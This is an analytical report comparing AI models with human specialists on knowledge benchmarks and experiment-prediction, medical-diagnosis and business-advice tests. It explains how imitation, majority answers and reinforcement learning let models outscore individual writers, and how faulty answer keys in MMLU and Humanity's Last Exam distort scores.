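Suppose ten chemists average 60% on a chemistry test, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten would typically score about 75%. Three average chemists who make mistakes independently would score 65% by voting, as in the earlier voting example. They would score 94% if they talked through each question and always recognised the right answer when one of them had it. A model that scores 70% would beat the average chemist and the voting group, but lose to the best chemist and the group that talks.

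Real groups probably do less well than that, because people with the same training tend to have the same gaps, and the person who is right doesn't always win the argument. But a hospital or a law firm can put several specialists on a hard problem, so a group is often the most realistic comparison. Researchers also test groups the least. Most studies report the specialists' average score, and many give each person too few questions to identify the best specialist.

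### Biology and chemistry questions

The Virology Capabilities Test gave each expert questions matched to their own experience. The experts still averaged only 22.2%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help people without specialist training. Novices who could use models averaged 27.7%.

An answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct option and no wrong ones. On a question with five options, a virologist who judges each option correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right only 22% of the time. So the experts' low average doesn't mean they know only a fifth of their field.

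The same study used two related tests, on human pathogens and on molecular biology. On the pathogen test, experts averaged 31.0%, models working alone 41.1%, and novices with models 41.3%. On the molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%, but the best model working alone scored 49.2%. The novices might have done better by submitting that model's answers unchanged. Comparing specialists only with people using AI can therefore make the specialists look stronger than they would in a comparison with the AI alone.

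On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices using models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. In all these tests, the experts' scores are averages, so some experts will have scored higher.

ChemBench tests knowledge across chemistry, roughly as MMLU does across all subjects. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a set of 2,634 questions and reports scores of 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for o1. The difference is small, given o1's longer reasoning. Another comparison, on a shorter version of the test, showed no difference between o1 and two settings of a smaller reasoning model.

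One explanation is that test-takers can often answer ChemBench's multiple-choice questions by ruling out the bad options, without working through the chemistry. Chemists can do this too, so it doesn't necessarily favour the models. But a model that outscores chemists on such questions may know more chemical facts than they do and still be worse at solving an unfamiliar problem with no options to choose from.

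### Predicting the results of experiments

Specialists might be expected to do best on questions whose answers are not yet in any textbook. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 prediction tasks. Each task describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and the model must predict what they found. It used only papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and the models couldn't search the web. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right.

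Scientists who had not written any of the tasks got about 20% right. The published percentages for their degrees and fields fit a group of 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates. Their scores in the three sciences fit a total of 82 right answers out of 405, which suggests that each task had one human answer and that each person did about ten tasks. If so, the best model's six-point lead is about as large as the margin of error, so the model may not have been better than the average specialist.

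Ten tasks are also far too few to identify the best specialist. Even if all 39 people had a one-in-five chance of getting each task right, the top scorer would probably get five out of ten.

Sehwag and colleagues divided the tasks into 33 subfields and matched them to each person's specialism. Some matches were loose, as their list of participants' fields includes zoology for optics tasks and software engineering for immunology tasks. This may have lowered the human score, so 20% is perhaps best read as the score of scientists working in or near their own fields.

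Human accuracy was 26% in physics and 23% in biology, but only 9% in chemistry. About 40% of all the tasks were multiple-choice, with three or four options. If the share was the same in chemistry, and each question had one right option, someone who guessed at random on those and left the rest blank would have scored between 10% and 13%. The scientists probably scored lower than this because their knowledge of chemistry led them to expect different results from the ones the experiments produced.

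The scientists had a much clearer advantage in judging their own predictions. They rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their predictions were correct about 5% of the time on tasks they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on tasks they gave the highest. The models' predictions were correct about 20% of the time whatever rating the models gave.

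The highest rating must have been fairly rare. If x is the share of tasks that received it, and the scientists were right at least 5% of the time on the others, then

80x + 5(1 − x) ≤ 20, so x ≤ 0.2.

That group could have included at most a fifth of the tasks, or about 80. Even so, a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip would benefit more from a specialist who is usually right about a few of them than from a model that is right about a quarter of them but doesn't indicate which. Specialists and models could also work together, because the models did better on tasks the scientists had rated as predictable.

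Newer models may well do better on SciPredict. Models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam tended to score higher on SciPredict too, though the correlation was moderate (.46), and the leading score on that exam has risen a lot since. But if a model was trained in 2026, its training data may include the papers behind the tasks, so a fair test would need new tasks.

### Medical cases that cross specialties

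In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system starts with a little information about a patient, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its theories as results come in. One language model plays five doctors with different jobs. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for mistakes.

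Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI system was 83% accurate on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors working without reference materials were right in 22% of the hard cases. Textbooks and internet searches therefore added 14 points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the system.

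King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that, in an earlier round of the research, the system had solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate. The doctors were 21 British and American generalists who scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. They could not use search engines or textbooks, or ask a colleague, so the 36% is a much fairer human figure than the 19.9%.

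The doctors' score is still not a specialist's score. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors weren't specialists working together, which is how a hospital would normally handle difficult cases.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the research, describes one of the study's cases, a patient who had been falling over for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve problems, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and low-fruit diet, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

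The clues in this case belong to neurology, haematology, dentistry, surgery and nutrition. A collection of such cases is therefore a broad knowledge test within medicine, and a single specialist has the same difficulty with it as a physicist has with MMLU. Suppose the cases were spread evenly over 15 specialties, and a specialist was right in 90% of cases in their own specialty but did no better than the generalists, at 36%, in the other 14. Their total would be

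(90 + 14 × 36) / 15 = 39.6%.

That is less than four points better than the generalists. But if every case went to the right specialist, the composite expert score would be 90%, seven points above MAI-DxO.

Sending each case to the right specialist is part of the diagnosis, however. The patient with weak legs might well have gone to a neurologist first. If a share r of the cases reach the right person, and the rest reach specialists who do no better than generalists, the accuracy is

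90r + 36(1− r) per cent.

If specialists got 90% of cases in their own fields right, hospitals would have to refer patients to the right specialist 87% of the time to match the system's 83%. A team that meets to discuss the patient might do better, since the haematologist can object when the neurologist is wrong. But the 90% is a made-up figure, because the study didn't test specialists on cases from their own fields. If their real accuracy were 80%, they would score three points below the system even with perfect referrals.

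Microsoft has said that AI "doesn't face the trade-off" between depth and breadth, as Ticong (2025) reports in *The Rise of the AI Doctor*. The comparison with generalists is good evidence of breadth but much weaker evidence of depth. Testing depth would require comparing the AI with cardiologists on the heart cases and with neurologists on the nerve cases.

In another study, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of patients already treated in a real emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three stages, from arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Because the cases came from hospital records rather than a medical journal's selection of puzzling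 cases, the result makes it less likely that AI does well only on unusual published cases. But emergency medicine also requires broad knowledge, because patients arrive with all kinds of problems.

### A test of business advice that people win easily

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) found that humans outscored models by a large margin. The researchers recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. The questions cover finance, marketing, general business and product decisions, and require long written answers. Each question's writer also made a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should include.

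Six models answered all the questions without tools. For 33 questions, the author also wrote an ideal answer. Two other experts in the field then graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. They scored its general quality from 1 to 5, marked it against the checklist and ranked all the answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it scored at least 3 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

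| On the same 33 questions | Human experts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| General quality, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first | 74% | 9% |

Fable 5, the best of the six models, solved 56.9% of all 413 questions. The main results compare this with the experts' 92.4%, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. On the 33 questions that both answered, which is a fairer comparison, the experts' lead is even larger.

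Almost all of the experts' lead depends on the checklist. On general quality, they were only 0.29 points ahead, and Fable 5's average was well above the 3 points needed for a pass. Fable 5 failed most questions because its answers left out things on the checklist. The experts had written the checklist themselves, so it isn't surprising that they did well on it.

In one of the published questions, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo on whether to open 300 stores in Italy, enter a joint venture there, or invest mainly in automation at home and run a small Italian trial. The model recommended the third option and gave reasons, but the two markers gave it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8 on the checklist. Among other things, the question's author wanted a discussion of the political risk from job losses, which the question never mentions, and investment costs for each of the five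 years, broken down by type.

The first requirement may well reflect real expertise. Somebody who has run a company in Germany knows that automation means job losses, which mean trouble with unions. The yearly breakdown looks more like one author's idea of a good memo, and another experienced executive might have left it out to keep to one page. The markers also disagreed about the answer's general quality, with one giving it 5 out of 5 for practicality and the other giving it 2.

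The way Arnal and colleagues chose the questions also worked against the models. An automatic check rejected questions that gave away what was on the checklist. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to answer each question, and if its answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. An author could pass this second check by adding requirements that were missing from the model's answers, whether or not a colleague would have included them.

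The rankings are better evidence that the human answers were good. The markers were not the authors, yet they ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, compared with 14% if they had picked at random from the seven answers. Seeing the checklist may have influenced them, and they may sometimes have recognised a human writing style. But it is hard to explain so large a difference by those effects alone, and it is reasonable to conclude that someone who has lived through a business problem can give better advice about it than the models of mid-2026 could.

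### How much does it help to have written the question?

A specialist who writes a test question knows its answer, but a colleague in the same field may not. For example, a doctor can write a question about a rare disease they once treated, and most doctors in the same specialty may never have seen a case. Likewise, specialists may not know the answers to Humanity's Last Exam questions that others in their field wrote.

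The measured lead on such a test has two parts:

author − model = (author − colleague) + (colleague − model).

The experts' 53-point lead over Fable 5 in EuroExec combines the advantage of having written the questions with any real lead specialists have. If other executives in the same field solved 65% of the questions without seeing the checklists, their real lead would be about 26 points. If they solved 39%, they would have no lead. Arnal and colleagues could have separated the two parts by having each expert answer a few questions written by somebody else, but they didn't.

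SciPredict avoids the problem because the people who took the test hadn't written it, and the answers came from experiments rather than opinion. The human score was about 20%. The tasks are too different to compare this score directly with EuroExec's 92%, but specialists can clearly do badly on questions in their own field that someone else chose.

When authors also rewrite their questions until a model fails, they can widen or narrow other specialists' real lead over the model. The lead widens if the model's answers leave out points that are common knowledge among specialists. If a colleague would miss the same points as the model, the rewriting lowers both scores and leaves only the author ahead.

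### Results by type of question

The table includes the law exams from the previous section, where the human competitors were candidates or students rather than experienced lawyers.

| Type of question | Result so far | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions with fixed answers | Models above the average specialist | Groups of specialists |
| Predicting experiments | The best models of 2025 about level with specialists, but much worse at knowing when they were right | Newer models on newer experiments |
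| Very hard medical cases | An AI system far above generalists | Specialists on cases in their own field, and hospital teams |
| Multiple-choice law exams | A model above the top candidates on four Indian exams | Experienced lawyers |
| Written law exams | The best people level with models or ahead | Newer models, with several markers for each answer |
| Long business advice | People who wrote the questions far above models | Colleagues who haven't seen the checklist |

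Models do best on questions that contain all the necessary information and have one answer that a marker can check, but people do better when a good answer depends on things the question leaves out, such as how a German union will react. None of these studies tested the strongest human opponent, a group of specialists who could discuss the questions with each other.

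## How can a model trained on human writing outscore every writer?

A language model learns most of its facts from text that people wrote, yet it can score higher on a broad knowledge test than any of those people. This is mostly because it combines knowledge from many people, each of whom knows only a small part of the total. Another reason is that developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them.

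### How pooling works

Pooling takes three steps:

1. People write mostly about what they know. Virologists write most of the papers on viruses, and tax lawyers write most of the guides to tax law.
2. During training, the model predicts each piece of a text from the words before it. After half a paragraph on how a virus enters a cell, the best prediction is whatever a virologist would write next.
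3. A test question about viruses resembles virologists' writing, so the model gives the kind of answer that virologists give.

In an example from Cunningham, the same model sounds like a hydrologist when asked about water and like an entomologist when asked about insects. The model doesn't need a list of experts to do this.

Suppose specialists are right 90% of the time in their own subject, and laypeople are right 40% of the time. A simple model answers each question by copying a randomly chosen piece of writing on the subject.

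| Who writes about the subject | Calculation | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% specialists, 20% laypeople | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% | 80% |
| 20% specialists, 80% laypeople | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% | 50% |

Suppose a test has ten equally weighted subjects, and the specialists in each subject are laypeople in the other nine. A specialist scores 90% in one subject and 40% in the rest, for a total of (90 + 9 × 40) / 10, or 45%. In the first case the model scores 80% in every subject, so it beats every writer's total by 35 points, even though it scores ten points below the specialists in each subject.

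Even in the second case, the model's 50% is higher than anyone's total. If specialists write a share s of the text in each of n subjects, the model scores 40 + 50s per cent and each specialist scores 40 + 50/n per cent overall, so the model outscores every specialist when s is greater than 1/n. That threshold is 10% with ten subjects and under 2% with MMLU's 57.

If the ten kinds of specialist all wrote equally about everything, s would be one tenth, and the model would only tie with them. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that if a model copies a group of experts, each equally likely to be the source of any answer, it scores the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one.

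Abreu and colleagues worked out what has to change for a copying model to outscore two experts, a and b. Write r for an expert's accuracy on a question and g for the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. The average over all questions of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

must be greater than zero. In other words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it.

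### What if the model always picks the most common answer?

A model that copies its training text gives each answer as often as that answer appears in the text. Developers can make a model favour the most common answers by lowering a setting called the temperature. At temperature T, the model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the answer's probability in the text. When T is close to zero, the model nearly always gives the most common answer.

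This helps a lot when people make different mistakes. In the second case above, half of the written answers are right. If the rest are spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets about 17%. A copying model is right 50% of the time. That rises to 75% at a temperature of 0.5 and 96% at 0.25. A model that always picks the most common answer is right every time.

A model can learn the right answer even when people write as much about what they don't know as about what they do. If one person in ten knows the answer and the other nine guess at random among four options, the right answer gets 32.5% of the mentions on average and each wrong one gets 22.5%. With enough text, the right answer will be the most common one, so a model that gives the most common answer will be correct.

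But people often make the same mistake. Suppose laypeople write 80% of the text on some question, and 20% of them know the answer while 70% believe the same myth. If the other writers are right 90% of the time, the right answer gets 34% of the mentions and the myth gets at least 56%. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the text would be right about a third of the time, and a model that picks the most common answer would always be wrong.

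Cunningham expected models to do badly on topics where the least knowledgeable people write the most, such as conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudosciences. In 2023, when asked about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as if astrology were true.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham lists five ways in which a program trained to imitate people could beat them. The third column applies to multiple-choice tests.

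| Mechanism | What happens | Human score it can help to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People's scattered mistakes cancel out | Best single person |
| Specialization | Each question gets an answer typical of people who know the field | Best single person |
| Interpolation | The model combines things that different people know | Per-question best |
| Priors | The model starts from better assumptions and finds patterns people missed | Per-question best |
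| Tacit knowledge | The model learns something people can do but can't explain | Per-question best |

Either of the first two can be enough to beat the best single person, but they only select among answers that people have given. To beat a score made up of the best human answer to each question, a model must give an answer that nobody gave, which requires at least one of the other three.

Interpolation is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Suppose a bicycle with a basket and a light costs $600. One person knows that it costs $560 without the basket, and another knows that it costs $570 without the light. Neither can work out the price of the bicycle alone. A model that has read both people's writing can subtract $40 for the basket and $30 for the light to get $530, assuming the extras have fixed prices.

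In Cunningham's hypothetical example of better priors, a model trained on astronomical records picks up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Its answers would then depend on the wording of the question. It would probably give the astronomers' prediction if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but if asked to complete a record of an observation on that date, it might use the cycle and be more accurate.

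On tacit knowledge, Cunningham notes that people can often recognise good work they couldn't produce. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. However, the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the readers were judging.

In principle, a model could outscore everyone on MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam with the first two mechanisms alone, since somebody knew the answer to each question. But that person may never have published the answer. In that case, the model has to combine facts from several sources or work out the answer, even though it is only matching someone who already knew it.

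### Chess programs that beat the players they learned from

Zhang and colleagues tested the noise mechanism with chess. They trained three small language models on games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games for the period they used. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The training data listed each game's moves and result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

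Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. The first model was therefore about 500 rating points stronger than the best players it had learned from. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% of the points in games against the weaker player.

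At the normal temperature of 1, the models did not surpass the players they were trained on, as the proof predicts. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players usually make reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and that their blunders differ.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too similar, and they found less variety in the stronger groups' moves. If players tend to make the same mistake in a position, picking the most common move won't remove it. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the experiment shows that a model can remove human errors, and is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

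### Simulated experts and invented facts

Chess has no separate subjects, so it can't show how a model combines specialities. Abreu and colleagues studied this with a large web of facts about invented people, places and things. Because the facts were fictional, no model could have learned them earlier. Simulated experts with different knowledge wrote short paragraphs, and the researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and tested them on the facts. They ran three kinds of experiment:

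- **Denoising.** Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its likeliest answer. On any given fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.
- **Selection.** The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different specialities. In one version each expert knew 10% of the facts, and in another only 1%. With enough experts who wrote mostly about their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. It dropped when experts wrote more about areas they didn't know.
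- **Generalization.** Some questions needed two facts that no single expert knew, for instance who wrote a book and where that author was born. The model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the steps, it got over 60%.

Writing out the steps helps because it splits a hard question into two easy ones. To say where a work's author was born, the model first names the author and then has to recall only that person's birthplace. At least one expert knew each of those facts, though not necessarily the same expert.

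The selection experiment is the closest to a broad knowledge test, and it shows that pooling can work with extremely narrow experts. But the conditions were unusually good, because the experts wrote in fixed sentence patterns and every fact had an expert who wrote about it. Real text is messier, and many facts hardly appear in it.

### Facts that few people write about

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

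Language models seem to do worse on questions about obscure things because they trained on fewer relevant documents, not because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues removed all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many documents. The human results also suggest that questions about rare facts aren't harder, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them.

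More recent models remember rare facts better, but the gap remains. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They wrote four-option questions about names that appear in that data either very often or exactly once.

| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent names | 87% | 92% |
| Names that appear once | 54% | 68% |
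| Events after the training data ends | 33–34% | 44% |

The last row shows how well the models can guess, since they can't have read about those events. The larger model scored 44%, well above the 25% expected by chance, so some of its 68% on names it had seen once probably also comes from good guessing. The 44% may understate its guessing ability, because the researchers had removed the questions that any of the models could answer without seeing the answer options.

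*NanoKnow* (2026), another study with open training data, found that accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared often in that data as on questions whose answers were rare. Giving the model documents to read made frequency matter less, as Kandpal and colleagues had also found.

### How much can a model store?

Larger models can hold more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored them from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 of the models, the following formula explained 60% of the variance in the scores:

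score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters does equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

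The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because it could choose the ten most famous of more than a million works on climate change but had to name almost a third of everything written on school dropout. The estimate also extends the formula far beyond any model in the study.

A model's size also limits how much it can store. Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters can hold about 8 gigabytes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model of that size, puts the model's main training text at about 5.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 22,000 gigabytes, almost 3,000 times what the model could store. Much of the text repeats the same facts, which reduces how much the model needs to store,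 but it still can't store everything.

Storing facts from Wikipedia is no longer the main problem for leading models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage preceding it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions were in reverse, such as asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played its first gig.

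GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall at least a quarter of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63% of those it had stored. For the most visited pages, it stored 99.5% of the facts and recalled 85% of those.

Reasoning let models built for it recover between 40% and 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Claude Fable 5.1 gained only one point in factual accuracy from its highest effort setting, because that comparison was between a lot of reasoning and slightly less. Wikipedia is also an easy case, because developers are especially likely to include it in training. Many of the specialist facts in Humanity's Last Exam may appear in only a few papers, and models may not have stored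 them at all.

Pooling can also lose information when sources disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on little-known facts with more than one verified answer. The best of the very large open models gave every verified answer 52% of the time, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5%. Leading models nearly always gave at least one. In some cases, a model with reasoning turned on treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

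### What does reinforcement add?

Imitation alone can produce high scores. Before any reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model scored between 71% and 84% on MMLU's four groups of subjects, averaging about 77%. Seed 36B, the strongest base model in the same comparison, averaged about 85%. These scores are within the 70% to 85% range guessed for the best single person. But even Olmo 3's early training wasn't pure imitation of ordinary writing, because its developers had added practice questions to the text.

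In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. If correct answers earn the reward, the model no longer has to write what a person would have written. It can learn to prefer an answer that was in the minority in its training text.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers improves a model's memory for facts. They trained three small models on factual questions without letting them reason first, and made sure that none of the facts in training appeared in the test. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. On a set of questions people typed into Google, Meta's Llama 3.1 improved from 30% to 46%.

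The models apparently contained many of these answers already. Yang and colleagues had each model answer the same questions 128 times before the reinforcement. When the right answer came up only 9 to 16 times, the trained model gave it as its top answer in about half of the cases. A majority vote among 32 answers from the original model helped very little, because voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Reinforcement can therefore correct some errors that remain after pooling.

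*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning improves a model's access to existing knowledge rather than adding facts. Part of this improvement comes from learning to reason. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when the researchers made them skip their reasoning.

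The gains can be larger in mathematics. Ye and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 with and without reinforcement learning on school maths problems that weren't in the training data. The version without it had learned only from worked examples.

| | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one attempt | 18% | 74% |
| 7 billion parameters, best of eight attempts | 69% | 94% |
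| 32 billion parameters, one attempt | 76% | 88% |
| 32 billion parameters, best of eight attempts | 96% | 97% |

Before reinforcement learning, the larger model could already solve nearly all the problems in eight attempts, so the training mainly made it more likely to succeed on the first. After training, the smaller model solved many more problems in eight attempts than it had before, which suggests that it had learned something new. This kind of training may partly explain why leading models do better on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond than on the knowledge half.

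Reinforcement did not help the three models with the hardest facts that Yang and colleagues tested. The models scored about 4% to 5% on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, both before and after the training. They had almost never produced the right answers before the training, so it had very little to reward.

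## Do wrong answer keys, leaked questions and test format explain the scores?

On broad knowledge tests, people and models sometimes lose a mark for a correct answer because the answer key is wrong. A model also sometimes gets a mark without knowing the answer, because the question was in its training data or the options give the answer away. These problems could overturn the claim that a model outscores any one person only if they raise the model's score by more than its lead, or help models much more than people.

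### Faulty questions in MMLU

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues audited 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. Fourteen experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the official answer. They looked for the question's original source where they could. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The last column below is an assumption about how those faults would affect the score of someone who knew everything.

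| Fault | Share of MMLU | Marks that a perfect test-taker would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | Half |
| More than one right option | 1.54% | Half |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% | All |
| No right option | 0.62% | Three quarters |

Many of the faults look like copying mistakes. In college chemistry, 25 of the 100 questions were faulty. Some ran over several lines in the original, and in MMLU the end of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. One econometrics question depends on an "equation 16" that isn't there. The answer key for a formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

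Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100 sampled, and 33 of those 57 had a wrong official answer. But virology has only 166 questions in total, so it contributes about a tenth of MMLU's faults. Professional law contributes about 30%, because it has 1,534 questions and 18% of those sampled were faulty. Most of the faulty law questions had more than one right option. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no faults in the sample.

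### The highest score that knowledge can earn

If a share e of the questions is faulty, and a perfect test-taker still gets the mark on a share m of them, their score is

1 − e(1 − m).

Under the assumptions in the table, m is about 37%, so the ceiling on MMLU is about 96%. If m were zero, the ceiling would be 93.5%. A model can score above the ceiling only by luck or by learning the mistakes in the answer key, so a model that scores 97% doesn't necessarily know more than one that scores 95%.

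Flawed questions also make rankings unreliable. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, ranked 16th in virology on all the questions, but tied for first when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound ones. The corrected ranking isn't much more reliable, because the sample had just 43 sound virology questions. The models in first place scored 93% and those in fifth scored 91%, a difference of one question.

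Faulty questions can't explain o1's score of about 92% on the whole test, though. In the worst case, o1 matched the official answer on every faulty question and deserved none of those marks. Its accuracy on the sound questions would then be (92 − 6.49) / 93.51, or 91.4%. A person who scored 85%, the top of the range guessed earlier for the best individual, and missed every faulty question would have an accuracy of 85 / 93.51, or 90.9%, on the sound ones. Even this very unlikely combination leaves o1 slightly ahead.

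Faulty questions matter more when models are compared with the 89.8% expert estimate. Where that estimate comes from exam results, the candidates took the real exams rather than MMLU's faulty copies. If experts got 89.8% of the sound questions right and a third of the faulty ones, they would score about 86% on MMLU, so the published comparison is somewhat unfair to the models.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

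Experts dispute a much larger share of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the text-only biology and chemistry questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

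Selecting questions that leading models got wrong probably made the problem worse, because the models' answers would almost never match a wrong official answer. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempted questions, or 2,100, had wrong official answers, and nearly all of those were among the 13,000 that the models got wrong. The error rate would have risen from 3% to about 16% before human review began.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers across the exam. The rate was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and it rose to 25% if a single expert's objection counted as a disagreement. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting disagreements. If three reviewers each independently object by mistake to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of those questions will draw at least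 one objection.

The organisers had already paid the public to report errors. Phan and colleagues removed the questions with confirmed errors before they finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. After the audit, they set up HLE-Rolling, a separate version they can keep correcting, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, made the most thorough revision. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns below cover text-only questions with a change to the question or its answer.

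| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

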